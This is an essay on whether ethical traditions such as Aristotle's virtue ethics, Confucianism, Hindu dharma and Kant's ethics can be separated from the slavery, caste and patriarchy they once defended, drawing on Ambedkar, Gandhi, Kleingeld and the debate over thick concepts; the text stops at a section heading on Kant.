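# Can ethical traditions be detached from the hierarchies they once sanctioned?

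## What would it mean to detach an ethical tradition from a hierarchy?

An ethical tradition is a body of texts, concepts, practices and arguments about how to live that people inherit, dispute and hand down. Several of the most widely followed traditions developed in societies with slavery, castes or the legal rule of men over women, and many of their leading writers defended those arrangements in the same works in which they explained what a good life is. In this debate, a hierarchy is a ranking of groups by birth, sex, race or legal status that gives some groups authority over others or counts them as worth more. Ranking individuals by skill or character does not count as a hierarchy in this sense unless group membership determines their rank.

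Few people now defend the old rankings, but many still want the ethics that came with them. Philosophers teach Aristotle's account of virtue, Confucians value the duties that go with family roles, and many Hindus look to dharma for guidance. The separability claim is that a tradition's core principles survive, intact and recognisable, once its heirs drop the hierarchy. Whether this is true also matters to AI developers, because they now write down the values on which they train their models, and those values draw on existing traditions.

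Aristotle, writing in Athens in the fourth century BC, held that a good life consists in exercising virtues such as courage and justice, which people acquire through upbringing and practice. He also taught natural slavery, the doctrine that some people are by nature fit to be ruled as slaves and benefit from it. He wrote in *Politics* that from birth "some are marked out for subjection, others for rule". Callard (2020) points out in *Should We Cancel Aristotle?* that he thought women incapable of authoritative decisions. He also excluded manual labourers from citizenship in his ideal city.

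Confucian ethics goes back to the teaching of Confucius in China in the sixth and fifth centuries BC. Its central terms are *ren* (humaneness), *li* (ritual and proper conduct) and *junzi* (the morally cultivated person). In this tradition, people become good largely by filling their roles well, as child, parent, spouse or minister, and for most of its history those roles placed wives under their husbands.

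Dharma, in Hindu thought, means right conduct, duty and the order that duty upholds. Sanskrit texts tie many duties to varna, a fourfold ranking of Brahmins (priests and scholars), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (those who serve the other three). In practice, people live in castes, hereditary groups that mostly marry among themselves. The jurist B. R. Ambedkar, who came from a caste that others treated as untouchable, put the number of castes at four thousand. His *Annihilation of Caste* fiercely attacks the idea that reformers can separate dharma from caste. He wrote it as a speech in 1936, but the society that had invited him refused to let him give it. The official edition of his works, *Writings and Speeches*, includes the speech, a reply by Mohandas Gandhi and Ambedkar's answer to Gandhi.

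### Five kinds of dependence

The claim that an ethic "depends on" a hierarchy can mean several things, and an argument that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

The loosest connection between an ethical tradition and a hierarchy is that the same people accepted both. Callard mentions Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, who made anti-Semitic remarks. No proof in logic uses those remarks, so a reader can discard them and keep the logic. Footbinding in China is a harder case of the same sort. A contributor to *Confucianism and Sexism*, an online discussion about Confucian thought, traced the custom's "Confucian" reputation to the support of the Ming dynasty, which treated it as a badge of Han Chinese superiority, and to an undocumented legend that the philosopher Zhu Xi had promoted it. Neither involves a text. Yet another contributor recalled that the reformer Hu Shi faulted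 the Neo-Confucians for failing, in eight hundred years, to see that the practice was wrong. The complaint is a little unfair, since the Confucian poet Gong Zizhen severely attacked footbinding in the nineteenth century, but it has some force. If generations of sincere students learn an ethic and overlook a cruelty in their own households, either its principles do not cover that cruelty or the students habitually fail to apply them.

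One such way is a scope restriction, an unstated limit on whom a generally worded principle covers. Kleingeld (2019), in *On Dealing with Kant's Sexism and Racism*, gives a legal example. Nineteenth-century Dutch law gave the vote to "Netherlanders" who met certain conditions, such as paying enough tax. In 1883 Aletta Jacobs became the first woman to meet them, but the Dutch supreme court turned her down. It reasoned that "Netherlander" had to mean men only, because the law would have said so plainly if it had included women. She still had to pay the tax. The same general word therefore included women for taxation and excluded them for voting, and nobody could have known this from the wording alone. Kleingeld adds that the gap between wording and application also gave Jacobs something to appeal to, as it had Olympe de Gouges, who claimed the "rights of man" for women after 1789 and was guillotined.

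The connection is tighter where the hierarchy is a step in the argument, and what a reader loses by rejecting it depends on whether it is a conclusion or a premise. Aristotle argues roughly that the rational part of the soul rightly rules the irrational part, and that some people stand to others as the irrational part stands to the rational, because "the slave has no deliberative faculty at all" (in a passage reprinted by Macmillan). Therefore those people are rightly ruled. Natural slavery is a conclusion here, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise, most obviously the claim about slaves' minds, or find a fault in the inference. Aristotle thought anyone could observe that slaves' minds were deficient; according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (2019), he thought nature tended to mark their bodies too, making them strong enough for necessary labour. But in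 the same passage he also uses the ranking as a premise. He argues that since ruler and subject differ by nature, their virtues must differ as well, so courage or temperance cannot be quite the same in a master, a wife and a slave. A reader who rejects the hierarchy also loses this support for his claim about virtue.

A hierarchy may also be part of a word's meaning. Philosophers call a concept "thick" when it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "brave" do, and the description can include a ranking. One participant in *Confucianism and Sexism* argued that if *junzi* referred only to men, then everything the classical texts teach about the *junzi* concerns gender, and so does the whole Confucian conception of virtue. Another, Bill Haines, answered that most of what the *Analects* and the *Mencius* teach about the *junzi* translates into gender-neutral language without visible strain,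 much as the original political system of the United States did, though he allowed that there might be less visible problems.

Ambedkar raised a related objection to the Arya Samaj, a Hindu reform movement that wanted to keep the four varnas but assign people to them by worth instead of birth. He saw no need to keep the names, since people would honour a learned man without calling him a Brahmin. He also argued that as long as the names were in use, Hindus would associate them with a hierarchy of birth. Because this objection is about association, a reformer could reply that meanings change, but it is still a serious practical objection to redefining an old term and continuing to use it.

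Finally, a way of life may need other people's labour. In the part of the *Politics* reproduced on the site Classical Wisdom, Aristotle says that citizens of the best city must not be craftsmen, tradesmen or farmers, because such work is "inimical to virtue" and virtue requires leisure. The citizens own the land, but it must be farmed by "slaves, barbarians, or servants", in the wording of *A Treatise on Government*, an older English version of the same work. Because this dependence is material, a modern reader can reject everything Aristotle wrote about the slavish mind and still take as the model of a good life one that only people with servants can lead. Confucian ethics may be less exposed to this problem. Haines thought that patriarchy suits a view of public life as a full-time enterprise supported by an invisible staff, and that this view fits badly with the Confucian idea that public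 virtue grows out of family life.

### The removal test

One way to test whether an ethic depends on a hierarchy is to write it out as premises and conclusions, delete the hierarchical claim, and see what still follows. This removal test has four possible results. The remaining premises may contradict the hierarchy, so that deleting it makes the ethic more consistent. They may have no bearing on the hierarchy, as logic has none on Frege's prejudices. Some of the ethic's other conclusions may depend on the hierarchy and lose their support without it, as Aristotle's separate virtues for ruler and subject do. Or the remaining premises may entail the hierarchy, so that it follows again even after it is deleted.

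A small example shows how the test works and where it can mislead.

1. Each person should do the work they are fit for.
2. Birth fixes what each person is fit for.
3. So each person should keep the rank of their birth.

The argument has gaps. Inborn talent could vary from one child to the next, so premise 2 leads to hereditary occupations only if children are fit for the same work as their parents, and it leads to ranks only if some kinds of work stand above others. Defenders of caste tried to fill these gaps. According to Kumar's *An Untouchable Against the Aryans*, high-caste scholars linked caste to race and to the division of labour, and on that basis presented the hierarchy as a democratic system. Ambedkar challenged their factual claims. He quoted the geneticist William Bateson, who found nothing to suggest that the higher mental qualities follow any single system of transmission, and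 he asked what racial difference there was between a Brahmin of the Punjab and a Chamar (a member of an "untouchable" caste) of the same province.

Without premise 2, the conclusion no longer follows, but premise 1 remains a principle that many people would accept today. Since aptitudes differ within every family, premise 1 also counts against hereditary occupation. Ambedkar makes the same complaint about caste. He objects that it assigns tasks in advance by the parents' social status instead of by trained capacity. On this reading, the core of the tradition contradicts the hierarchy, which is the best result a defender of the tradition could hope for.

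This achieves less than it seems to, though. Premise 1 leaves open who decides what work a person is fit for, whether the soldier should rank above the sweeper, and whether people may refuse the work they are assigned. Ambedkar also objected to the lack of choice. He wrote that the division of labour under caste leaves no place for individual preference, and that a person who must follow a calling chosen by others is in a condition close to slavery. Assigning work perfectly by talent would not meet that objection.

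If "fit" means "born to", the result changes from "contradicts" to "entails", even though the wording of the premises stays the same. Premise 1 then means that each person should do the work they were born to. Premise 2 becomes true by definition, so deleting it removes nothing, and hereditary occupation follows from premise 1 alone.

Gandhi, the leader of India's independence movement, held the second version, or something very near it. In 1934 he explained the law of varna as the duty to fulfil the law of one's being by doing, in a spirit of service, "that to which one is born". In a conversation with an American clergyman, he asked why his son should not be a scavenger if he himself was one, since he considered that work in no way inferior to a clergyman's. The clergyman asked whether Lincoln should then have been a woodchopper rather than President, and Gandhi asked in reply why a woodchopper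 should not be President. He had removed the ranking but kept the assignment of work by birth. He and Ambedkar disagreed about whether that counts as giving up the hierarchy. Ambedkar rejected the Arya Samaj's version, which based varna on worth, but he thought it at least "a sensible and an inoffensive thing" and as different from caste by birth as chalk from cheese. He considered Gandhi's varna to be caste under another name, because both amount to following the ancestral calling whatever one's aptitude.

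The test is only as good as the version of the ethic it is applied to. If a reader writing out the premises puts "each person" where the original author tacitly meant each free man, the principle will pass easily, but the reader will learn nothing about what the author believed. The test also misses a dependence on labour, since an argument about courage need not mention the slaves who farm the citizens' land. It works well on hierarchies that are steps in an argument. For other kinds, most of the effort goes into interpreting the ethic before the test can be applied.

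### Bad origins

People often ask why anyone should take Aristotle's ethics seriously when he lived in a slave society and defended slavery. The standard reply is that this objection commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. The philosopher Boudry uses the example of smoking bans in Nazi Germany. The bans are no evidence that smoking is harmless, because the evidence of harm would be the same if the Nazis had never existed.

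Klement (2002) argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that whether a belief is true depends on its content. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, whoever holds it and for whatever reason. A belief's origin can still be evidence. If a reliable process produced the belief, such as good eyesight in daylight, that is a reason to think it true. But an unreliable origin is no reason to think a belief false, since even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. To argue from a belief's origin to its falsity, one would have to show that the process was "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

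A master's opinion on whether slavery is good for the slave seems to be a case, perhaps a rare one, where a belief's origin is a strong reason to doubt it. His interest pushes him toward the wrong answer, and the people best able to correct him have good reason to keep quiet. Nothing similar is true of his opinions about courage or friendship. The fact that slaveholders held a belief therefore counts heavily against it in some cases, but hardly at all in the rest.

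A tradition's ties to a hierarchy affect how much weight its thinkers' agreement deserves. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a forum post, points out that people trust a chess computer's move because of how the machine arrived at it, and that they have little choice when they cannot check the analysis themselves. People who appeal to the wisdom of a tradition reason in the same way that a view probably has some merit because many thoughtful people came to it over many centuries. The appeal is weaker if all of those people belonged to the group that the view favoured. Callard describes Aristotle as an observer who looked around, saw slavery and the subjection of women, and wrote what he saw into his ethical theory. This is an obviously flawed way to learn what people are like by nature, since he was looking at what subjection had already done to them.

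Defenders of a tradition sometimes invoke the genetic fallacy too broadly. It is a fair reply to the objection that bad people held a principle. But critics may instead object that the principle tacitly excluded women, rested on a premise about slaves, used a word that implies a ranking, or described a life only masters could live. These objections concern the principle's content, so calling them genetic does not answer them.

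### Saying what the core is

The opposite mistake is to define a tradition's core as whatever one happens to like in it. If "core" means the part without the hierarchy, any ethic is separable from its hierarchy by definition, which makes the separability claim worthless.

Gandhi's reply to Ambedkar comes close to doing this. Ambedkar had supported his case by quoting the Smritis, the Sanskrit texts that include the law codes. Gandhi answered that these contain much that nobody can accept as the word of God, that scripture "properly so-called" must stand the test of reason or spiritual experience, and that saints interpret it better than scholars. He wrote that caste had nothing to do with religion, and that the essence of Hinduism lay in one God as Truth and in ahimsa, or non-violence, as the law of the human family. He also argued that one should judge a religion by the best it has produced.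 Elsewhere he called varna an "immutable law of nature" and caste a monster disguised as varna.

Ambedkar granted that one should judge a religion by its best, but he asked why the best were so few and the worst so many. Ordinary believers did not sort genuine verses from interpolations. Most could not read the scriptures, and their teachers had told them that scripture commanded caste. By his account, none of the saints had attacked caste. They preached that all men were equal in the eyes of God, which he considered a very different proposition and one that nobody found dangerous. He also pointed out that Gandhi had shifted his position on what was essential to Hinduism. In one article, Gandhi wrote that varna was not part of its essence. A month later, he asked how anyone who rejected varna could call himself a Hindu, if varna was an integral part of the scriptures that define the religion.

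Ambedkar has the stronger argument in this exchange, though his own method is open to a similar complaint. He defined true religion as a matter of principles, which guide judgment, rather than rules, which dictate particular acts. He then found that Hinduism as contained in the Vedas and Smritis was a mass of rules, a code of law that people had mistaken for a religion. Someone who thinks detailed observance is central to religious life will reject that definition, and much of the conclusion depends on it.

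There may be no fact of the matter to settle such disputes. One contributor to *Confucianism and Sexism* wondered whether the early Confucians were the wrong sort of thing to have an essence. Haines suggested that the essence might be partly a social product, like the essence of knives, and that today it lies in a canon of texts. A third participant thought the answer depended on the hierarchy. He doubted that anything recognisably Confucian could do without hierarchical relationships altogether, but saw no reason why men had to hold the superior place. The most useful remark in the thread distinguishes rethinking one's commitments from interpreting or defending the texts, which people often confuse. Someone shaped by these texts may want to rethink their commitments in a way that is faithful to the texts, and that can be important work, but it doesn't show what the texts meant or justify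 what they actually say.

One modest safeguard for anyone who claims that an ethical tradition can be separated from a hierarchy is to say what the tradition's core is, and why, before looking at which parts are embarrassing. The reason might be that the rest of the ethic depends on it, that the canonical texts return to it constantly, or that practitioners have organised their lives around it. These criteria can conflict, as they did when Gandhi looked to the saints and Ambedkar to what the mass of believers did, but any of them can show that an embarrassing part belongs to the core.

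### Three positions

Many people argue that an ethical tradition can be separated from the hierarchy it sanctioned. Bryan Van Norden, a scholar of Chinese philosophy quoted in *Confucianism and Sexism*, sees nothing essentially sexist in Confucianism because it requires people to act according to their roles, and those roles need not be fixed or belong to one sex. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, taught that all rational beings have equal dignity, but he also defended the rule of men over women and, for most of his life, of whites over everyone else. Kleingeld quotes David McCabe, who takes a similar position. McCabe holds that Kant's views on race do not merit serious attention and that readers should focus on his moral theory.

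The opposing view, the entanglement claim, is that the hierarchy is part of the principles or concepts, so dropping it changes or destroys them. Charles Mills argued this about Kant, whose universal statements he read as covering only white men. Callard argues it about Aristotle. If a person's worth is the virtue they acquire in growing up, then people who cannot or do not acquire it have no grounds to demand equal respect, and she concludes that his philosophy is incompatible with human rights. People who accept the entanglement claim can still differ over what to do next, and neither Mills nor Callard wanted to discard the books. Callard defends teaching Aristotle, partly because he forces readers to work out what their own belief in equality rests on, and Mills later developed his own version of Kantianism.

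Kleingeld takes a middle position, which she calls remodelling: rebuilding the parts of a theory that the hierarchy shaped instead of only deleting the offensive statements. Her example is housework. Even without everything Kant wrote about the character of women, his political theory would lack any account of who should cook and clean, because he assumed that wives or servants would do it and never treated the question as a philosophical one. Kleingeld therefore agrees with the critics that deletion is not enough, and with the defenders that there is something worth rebuilding. It remains unclear how much of a tradition its heirs can rebuild before it becomes a different one. Ambedkar had heard that Hindus could draw principles of liberty, equality and fraternity from the Upanishads, the philosophical texts of the Vedic canon. He wrote that he could not say whether they could do so without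 "a complete remoulding", and he suggested calling such a change conversion.

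## Can a moral concept have a hierarchy built into its meaning?

Critics usually argue for the entanglement claim one tradition at a time, but the most general argument for it concerns moral language. If description and judgement are inseparable in some moral concepts, a tradition's vocabulary may itself contain a ranking. Its later followers could then remove every openly hierarchical statement and still keep the ranking.

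Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, introduced the term "thick concepts" in 1985. He contrasted them with thin ones such as good, bad, right and wrong, which evaluate a thing but hardly describe it. An act can be bad in many ways, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, it is selfish only if the agent gives herself some priority over other people.

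Some thick words seem to contain a ranking. Someone who calls a servant "uppity" describes him as behaving above his station and blames him for it. It would be hard to explain the word to a child without the idea that some people rank below others. Philosophers in this debate mostly discuss courage, cruelty and lewdness, so their conclusions need some adapting before they apply to hierarchies.

### A description with an evaluation added

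R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn both gave the simplest account of a thick concept, on which it is a description with an evaluation added. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, spell this out as the claim that a thing has certain descriptive properties and is good or bad for having them. They think this account fits a derogatory word like "Kraut", which means a German and also condemns Germans for being German. The description "German" alone determines whom the word applies to.

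If every thick concept worked like this, it would often be easy to detach a hierarchy. If the ranking was part of the evaluation, a reader could drop the evaluation and keep the description, losing only an attitude.

Blackburn thought that moral criticism depends on being able to separate a word's description from its evaluation. In his view, men who call adult women "cute" are reacting with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance, and a critic has to be able to identify that appearance first and then object to admiring it. The example doesn't quite prove his point, because even if the description and evaluation in "cute" are inseparable, the word may still imply something general about a childlike appearance, and the critic can object to admiring that in adults. Väyrynen (2009), in *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials*, also notes that many people who dislike the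 word for women happily use it for babies and puppies. They object to one application of the concept, not to the concept itself. A word can therefore help keep women in a lower position without that position being part of its meaning.

### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell attacked the simple account in 1981. His argument, slightly expanded, goes like this:

1. Suppose a thick concept is a neutral description with an evaluation added.
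2. Then the description alone fixes which things the concept covers.
3. So a person who grasped only the description could apply the word correctly to new cases, with no idea why the community admires or condemns those things.
4. Nobody could do this with a concept such as courage.
5. So no neutral description covers the same things as the concept, and the supposition is false.

The third step is about an outsider who fails to predict a community's usage because he tries to do so "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration", in the McDowell passage that Elstein and Hurka quote. McDowell saw no difficulty in predicting the usage without sharing the admiration. People who inherit a tradition and reject its hierarchy are rarely in this outsider's position, since they may understand very well what their grandparents admired and why.

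The fourth step is plausible because it is hard to say what the instances of a thick concept have in common. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used two examples to distinguish cruelty from causing deep suffering. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Cases like these suggest that evaluative concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the things they cover have no unity that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms, even after the kind of investigation that revealed the chemical composition of water. If that is right, the outsider fails because there is no neutral pattern for her to learn.

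Williams accepted McDowell's argument and drew a more historical conclusion from it. He held that thick concepts guide action, but that whether they apply depends on the facts. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity. Calling something infidelity is partly an evaluation, but the speaker must withdraw the charge if the accused broke no agreement. Such concepts have a point only within some way of life, as "chaste" does within a particular sexual morality and "noble" within a culture of honour.

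Williams then imagined a "hypertraditional" society, very uniform and unreflective, whose members think about ethics only in thick concepts. They can know that an act falls under such a concept. But a member who asks whether it is right to go on this way must ask in thin terms, and Williams thought that such reflection tends to make people give up the traditional concepts and lose the knowledge they expressed with them. If he is right, a reformer who asks whether her tradition's ranking is just has already begun to lose the concepts she hopes to save.

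A good objection to this is that a person can give up a conviction without losing the concept that went with it. Väyrynen imagines someone who learns to apply "lewd" and "lustful" and later decides that she misjudged people every time she did so. She has stopped using the words, but she doesn't seem to have forgotten how. She might also use a term of praise as a criticism. Williams's view seems more plausible for communities than for individuals, since a concept that nobody uses to guide conduct no longer has its old role, however well historians understand it.

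### How far the replies to McDowell succeed

Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can tell what an important thick concept covers without making some evaluations, but they deny that this makes the concept unanalysable. They argue that McDowell considered only analyses in which a description fully determines what the concept covers, and that a description can determine only part of it.

Their example is "distributively just". On their analysis, to call something distributively just is to call it good and to imply that it has some properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution that has them good. The concept does not specify what those properties are. Anyone who calls an act of helping a stranger distributively just is misusing the term, but a person who thinks equal shares are just and another who thinks people should get what they deserve are using the same concept. They disagree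 about which properties make a distribution good. A defender of caste who wanted goods divided by birth could presumably share the concept too, since the hierarchy would come from his view of which distributions are good and not from the concept itself. His opponents could then say that he is wrong about justice without accusing him of talking about something else.

They analyse virtues differently, by placing a second evaluation inside the description. A courageous act is good, and it involves accepting harm for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because, on the usual view, Greek civilisation was worth more than the evil of their deaths. Someone who dies resisting a robber's demand for "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy. So to know which acts are courageous, one must know which goals are worth the risk. A hierarchy can therefore affect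 how people use the word. A community that thinks a master's authority is worth dying for will call the men who die for it brave. The community's descendants can reject that goal and stop calling those men brave, while still using the same concept of courage.

Jonathan Dancy, who thinks that thick concepts are irreducible, objected to such analyses on the grounds that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some term. Elstein and Hurka have an answer to this. They agree that the descriptive part of "distributively just" picks out distributions, but it doesn't pick out which of them are just, and McDowell's opponents need no more than that.

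Elstein and Hurka readily admit that their argument does not refute everything their opponents might hold. An opponent could reply that judgements about courage come first, and that people learn which goals are good in the relevant way by seeing what courage demands. Elstein and Hurka allow that people may sometimes find out this way, but they insist that the goodness of the goal explains the courage, so the Spartans' stand was courageous because Greece was worth preserving. They call the opposing view logically possible but deeply implausible, which seems fair.

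Their analysis also offers a reformer less than Hare's would, because there is no neutral description that she can keep unchanged. She has to re-examine the evaluations her ancestors made in applying the word and replace those that depended on the ranking. This is closer to what Kleingeld calls remodelling than to deletion.

Even if McDowell was right and no such analysis works, it would not follow that any concept contains a hierarchy. He concludes that description and evaluation are inseparable, but the evaluation in "cruel" may be inseparable from its description without ranking any group above another. To reach the entanglement claim, a critic also needs the premise that nobody could make sense of the community's admiration without the ranking. That might be true of "uppity", but it is much less plausible for courage, and McDowell's argument doesn't help decide such cases.

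### "Lewd"

Some people decline to use a word because they reject the values that go with it. Oscar Wilde agreed to call a certain short story disgusting and horrible, but not blasphemous, which he said was "not a word of mine". Väyrynen calls a thick concept objectionable if the evaluation associated with it marks no real difference in value, and his favourite examples are "chaste" and "lewd". Calling a show lewd describes it, roughly, as a sexual display that goes beyond conventional limits, and conveys that it is bad for that reason. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word think going beyond those limits is not a fault in itself.

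The dispute is over how a word like "lewd" conveys condemnation, and it can be seen in a two-step argument: a dance is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd; it is lewd, so it is bad in a way. A person can accept the premise and deny that the dance is bad in any way, so at least one step must fail. Philosophers who hold that the condemnation is part of the meaning of "lewd" can reject the first step, because on their view a display must be bad to count as lewd. Väyrynen rejects the second, because in his view the meaning of "lewd" does not include the badness.

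If condemnation is part of the meaning of "lewd", someone who rejects the sexual morality behind it can truthfully say that no dance has ever been lewd. For her, the word applies to nothing, like "phlogiston", the name of a substance that chemists once wrongly thought escaped from burning things. If Väyrynen is right that it isn't part of the meaning, plenty of dances may be lewd without being any worse for it. She will still avoid the word, because most people who use it disapprove and her listeners will assume that she does too.

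Väyrynen's main evidence is that people who reject the disapproval conveyed by "lewd" don't want to call a show lewd, and are also reluctant to say that it isn't lewd, to ask whether it is, or to begin a sentence with "If it's lewd". Speakers who deny or question a claim normally don't commit themselves to what it asserts. The disapproval survives even then, so it seems to belong to the background of the conversation. He also points to sentences that don't sound contradictory, though they should if the evaluation were part of the meaning. One is the remark that Isolde, chaste or not, is no better for her sexual restraint. In another, from the philosopher Matti Eklund, a speaker says that a carnival was great fun but, sadly, not lewd, and hopes it will be lewd next year.

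Väyrynen developed this into a general theory of thick words in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), and Kyle defended the older view in *Review of The Lewd, the Rude, and the Nasty*. Kyle points out that "Anna stopped smoking" implies that Anna used to smoke, and so do "Anna didn't stop smoking" and "Did Anna stop smoking?", yet nobody infers that "stop" has no content beyond this background. "Lewd" might likewise convey disapproval twice, once as part of its meaning and once as background. Kyle also doubts that the apparently harmless denials are complete. A speaker who says that a lewd show is "not bad in any way" may be thinking of moral, aesthetic and social badness and leaving out the particular badness of lewdness. Väyrynen relies on the judgement that there is something conceptually wrong with calling it cruel to help a person flourish without making anyone worse off. Kyle's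 best point is that there is something equally wrong with the idea of being cruel without being bad to anyone.

Experiments have narrowed the options somewhat. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter tested whether a speaker can use a thick word and then take back the evaluation without sounding contradictory (The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes their method). That should be easy if the evaluation is an ordinary conversational hint, as when "I have to work" suggests that the speaker will miss the party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the results agree with the common judgement that it sounds wrong to call someone selfish for taking the last piece of cake and then deny meaning any criticism. Väyrynen, who wrote the entry, denies that this helps his opponents, since his theory also implies that speakers can't easily take the evaluation back so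 directly. He seems to be right about that, but the question remains open. Kyle shows that the evidence doesn't refute the older view, and neither side has shown that all thick words work alike.

Väyrynen stresses that the evaluation associated with a word comes across whatever the individual speaker intends. It depends on what people generally know about those who use the word, so it can fade, but only when enough speakers change their attitudes and their listeners come to expect the new ones. A reformer who wants to keep an old word but drop its ranking therefore cannot do so just by announcing a new meaning. Ambedkar made much the same complaint about the Arya Samaj's use of the varna names.

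### Changing a concept on purpose

Some philosophers think people should deliberately revise defective concepts, a project they call conceptual engineering or amelioration. Sally Haslanger, one of its best-known practitioners, proposed in a 2000 article that "woman" should mean, roughly, someone whom a society subordinates because of bodily features it takes as evidence of a female role in reproduction. Her definition builds a hierarchy into the concept in order to expose that hierarchy and help end it. The heirs of a tradition would instead want to remove a hierarchy from its concepts.

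The standard objection is that this changes the subject. Peter Strawson raised it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague ordinary concepts with exact ones. Strawson argued that if a philosophical problem arises from the ordinary concept, an answer that uses the new one does not solve it. *Changing the Subject* (Sundell, 2020) describes the general worry as someone asking about the F's and getting an answer about the G's. A student who asks whether a woman can be a *junzi* has some reason to feel cheated if the teacher says yes and then explains that he has redefined the word to include women.

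Herman Cappelen discussed the objection at length in *Fixing Language* (2018), and replied that a conversation can stay on the same topic while the meanings of its words change. Two people may both be talking about marriage, or freedom, even if they apply the word to different things. Sundell thinks this reply works if the objection rests on ordinary judgements about whether people are still discussing the same thing, but fails against another version of the objection. Pinder (2018), in *The Austerity Framework and semantic normativity*, finds Cappelen's reply inadequate and tries to repair it by distinguishing what a speaker means from what the speaker's words mean. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, complains that the debate is confusing because the participants start from very different accounts.

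Another reply is that changing the subject is often harmless. Chemists lost nothing when they stopped talking about phlogiston. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) describe the objection as the idea that a shift of topic makes an objectionable "break", but whether a break is objectionable depends on what the revision was for. Someone who only wants better concepts can accept the break. A defender of the separability claim cannot give this reply, because she says that the tradition's principles survive intact and recognisable. Strawson's objection is therefore a more serious threat to her position than to Haslanger's.

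Elstein and Hurka's account of justice gives her a partial answer. Where a concept leaves open what satisfies it, people can change their view of what does and still be talking about the same subject. But concepts have vague boundaries. Elstein and Hurka imagine a utilitarian who says that just distributions are whichever produce the most happiness. Some people will treat this as a rival theory of justice, others will say that he has abandoned justice, and Elstein and Hurka think there is no settled truth about who is right. There may also be no settled truth about whether some reformed traditions have kept their old concepts or replaced them.

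### What a critic has to show

"Vixen" means a female fox, so anyone who calls a male fox a vixen has not learned the word. If a term of praise applied only to men by definition, competent speakers would have heard its use for a woman as a similar mistake. That they found the idea shocking or false, or had never met such a woman, does not show that the term's meaning excluded women.

Past use alone cannot show whether a moral concept has a hierarchy built into its meaning. Suppose everyone a text praises with its highest term is a man. Its writers may have meant a kind of man. But they would have left the same examples if they had meant a kind of person and believed that no woman could become one, if they had lived where no woman got the chance, or if they had silently restricted a general word, as the Dutch court did with "Netherlander".

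Better evidence comes from cases where a woman plainly had the qualities that the word normally marked. Speakers might have extended the word to her, denied that she had the qualities, or granted them and still withheld the word. Extending it would count strongly against the critic. Denying the qualities suggests that the hierarchy lay in a belief about women, which the heirs can correct without changing the concept. The critic needs cases where speakers withheld the word from someone whose qualities nobody disputed, preferably more than one and with some explanation from the speakers, since a silent restriction could also lead them to withhold it.

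One can adapt McDowell's outsider for the same purpose by supposing that she understands everything a community admires except its ranking of groups, and asking whether she could predict how its members will use the word. If she makes mistakes only at the boundaries between groups, the ranking is affecting the word's use. This does not prove that the ranking is part of the word's meaning, because a widespread false belief about the lower group would lead her to make the same mistakes. The critic would have to find out how speakers used the word once they gave up that belief.

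It also matters which part of the meaning contains the ranking. A hierarchy is most firmly part of a concept when it belongs to the description. Someone who rejects the morality behind "lewd" can still use the word to describe a recognisable kind of behaviour. "Uppity" describes people as rising above their proper station, and if nobody is by birth below anybody else, that description fails. The word could then only mean defying the station that a society happened to assign. Väyrynen sets cases like this apart from his own. He notes that "sinful" may be objectionable because of its theology, and "sexual perversion" because it involves an idea of unnaturalness that applies to nothing.

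Some concepts therefore have a hierarchy in their meaning. Possible examples are Aristotle's magnanimity, the Confucian *junzi*, and the duties that dharma attaches to a person's station. For each of them, the critic must also show that the tradition's principles need the concept. An ethic can drop a word like "uppity" without loss, but if its central ideal had a hierarchy built into its meaning in the same way, its later followers would have to find another ideal.

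## Does a universal principle such as Kant's exclude hierarchy?

Kant defended two rankings of groups of people in the years when he was writing the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), although his ethics ought to be the easiest to separate from a hierarchy. Its central terms are "person", "rational being" and "end", and none of them refers to a station in life as "uppity" does. In the *Groundwork*, Kant argued for a single supreme principle, the categorical imperative, which he held to be valid for every rational being. One version, the Formula of Humanity, forbids using a human being merely as a means, because each has a dignity as an end in itself. A reader who applied the removal test to this principle would expect it to contradict any ranking of groups.

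### What Kant held, and when

Kant divided humanity into four races and ranked them by their capacity to think and to govern themselves, with whites at the top. Kleingeld reports that in drafts for his lectures in the 1780s, Kant wrote that Native Americans and black Africans "cannot govern themselves" and therefore serve only as slaves. He told students that India would be happier under European rule, and he explained which Africans made the most desirable slaves and said they had to be seized by force. He also referred to the ranking in print in 1788, a few months after publishing the *Critique of Practical Reason*, his second major work on ethics.

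Kant could have known better. Bernasconi (2003), in *Will the real Kant please stand up*, points out that Kant had access, in a single periodical, to both the pro-slavery writer James Tobin's account of freed slaves and the abolitionist James Ramsay's. Kant chose Tobin's, though he had acknowledged in a book review that people could use such reports to prove whatever they liked.

Kant stopped ranking the races in the mid-1790s. In *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship*, Kleingeld (2024) lists the lecture transcripts that contain the ranking, and the last dates from 1793–94. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant condemned the European powers for conquering peoples overseas and counting them "as nothing". The anthropology textbook he published in 1798 no longer described the characters of the races.

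He never similarly revised his views on women. In 1764 he wrote that he hardly believed them capable of principles, and in 1798 he still held that men's natural strength and courage gave men the right to command. He knew of women scientists but called them aberrations. His *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) gives every human being an innate right to freedom, which includes being one's own master, but it makes the husband his wife's master. It classes all women as "passive citizens", who cannot vote. Male servants are passive citizens too, but Kant insisted that they must be able to work their way up to active citizenship.

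### Whom does "every human being" cover?

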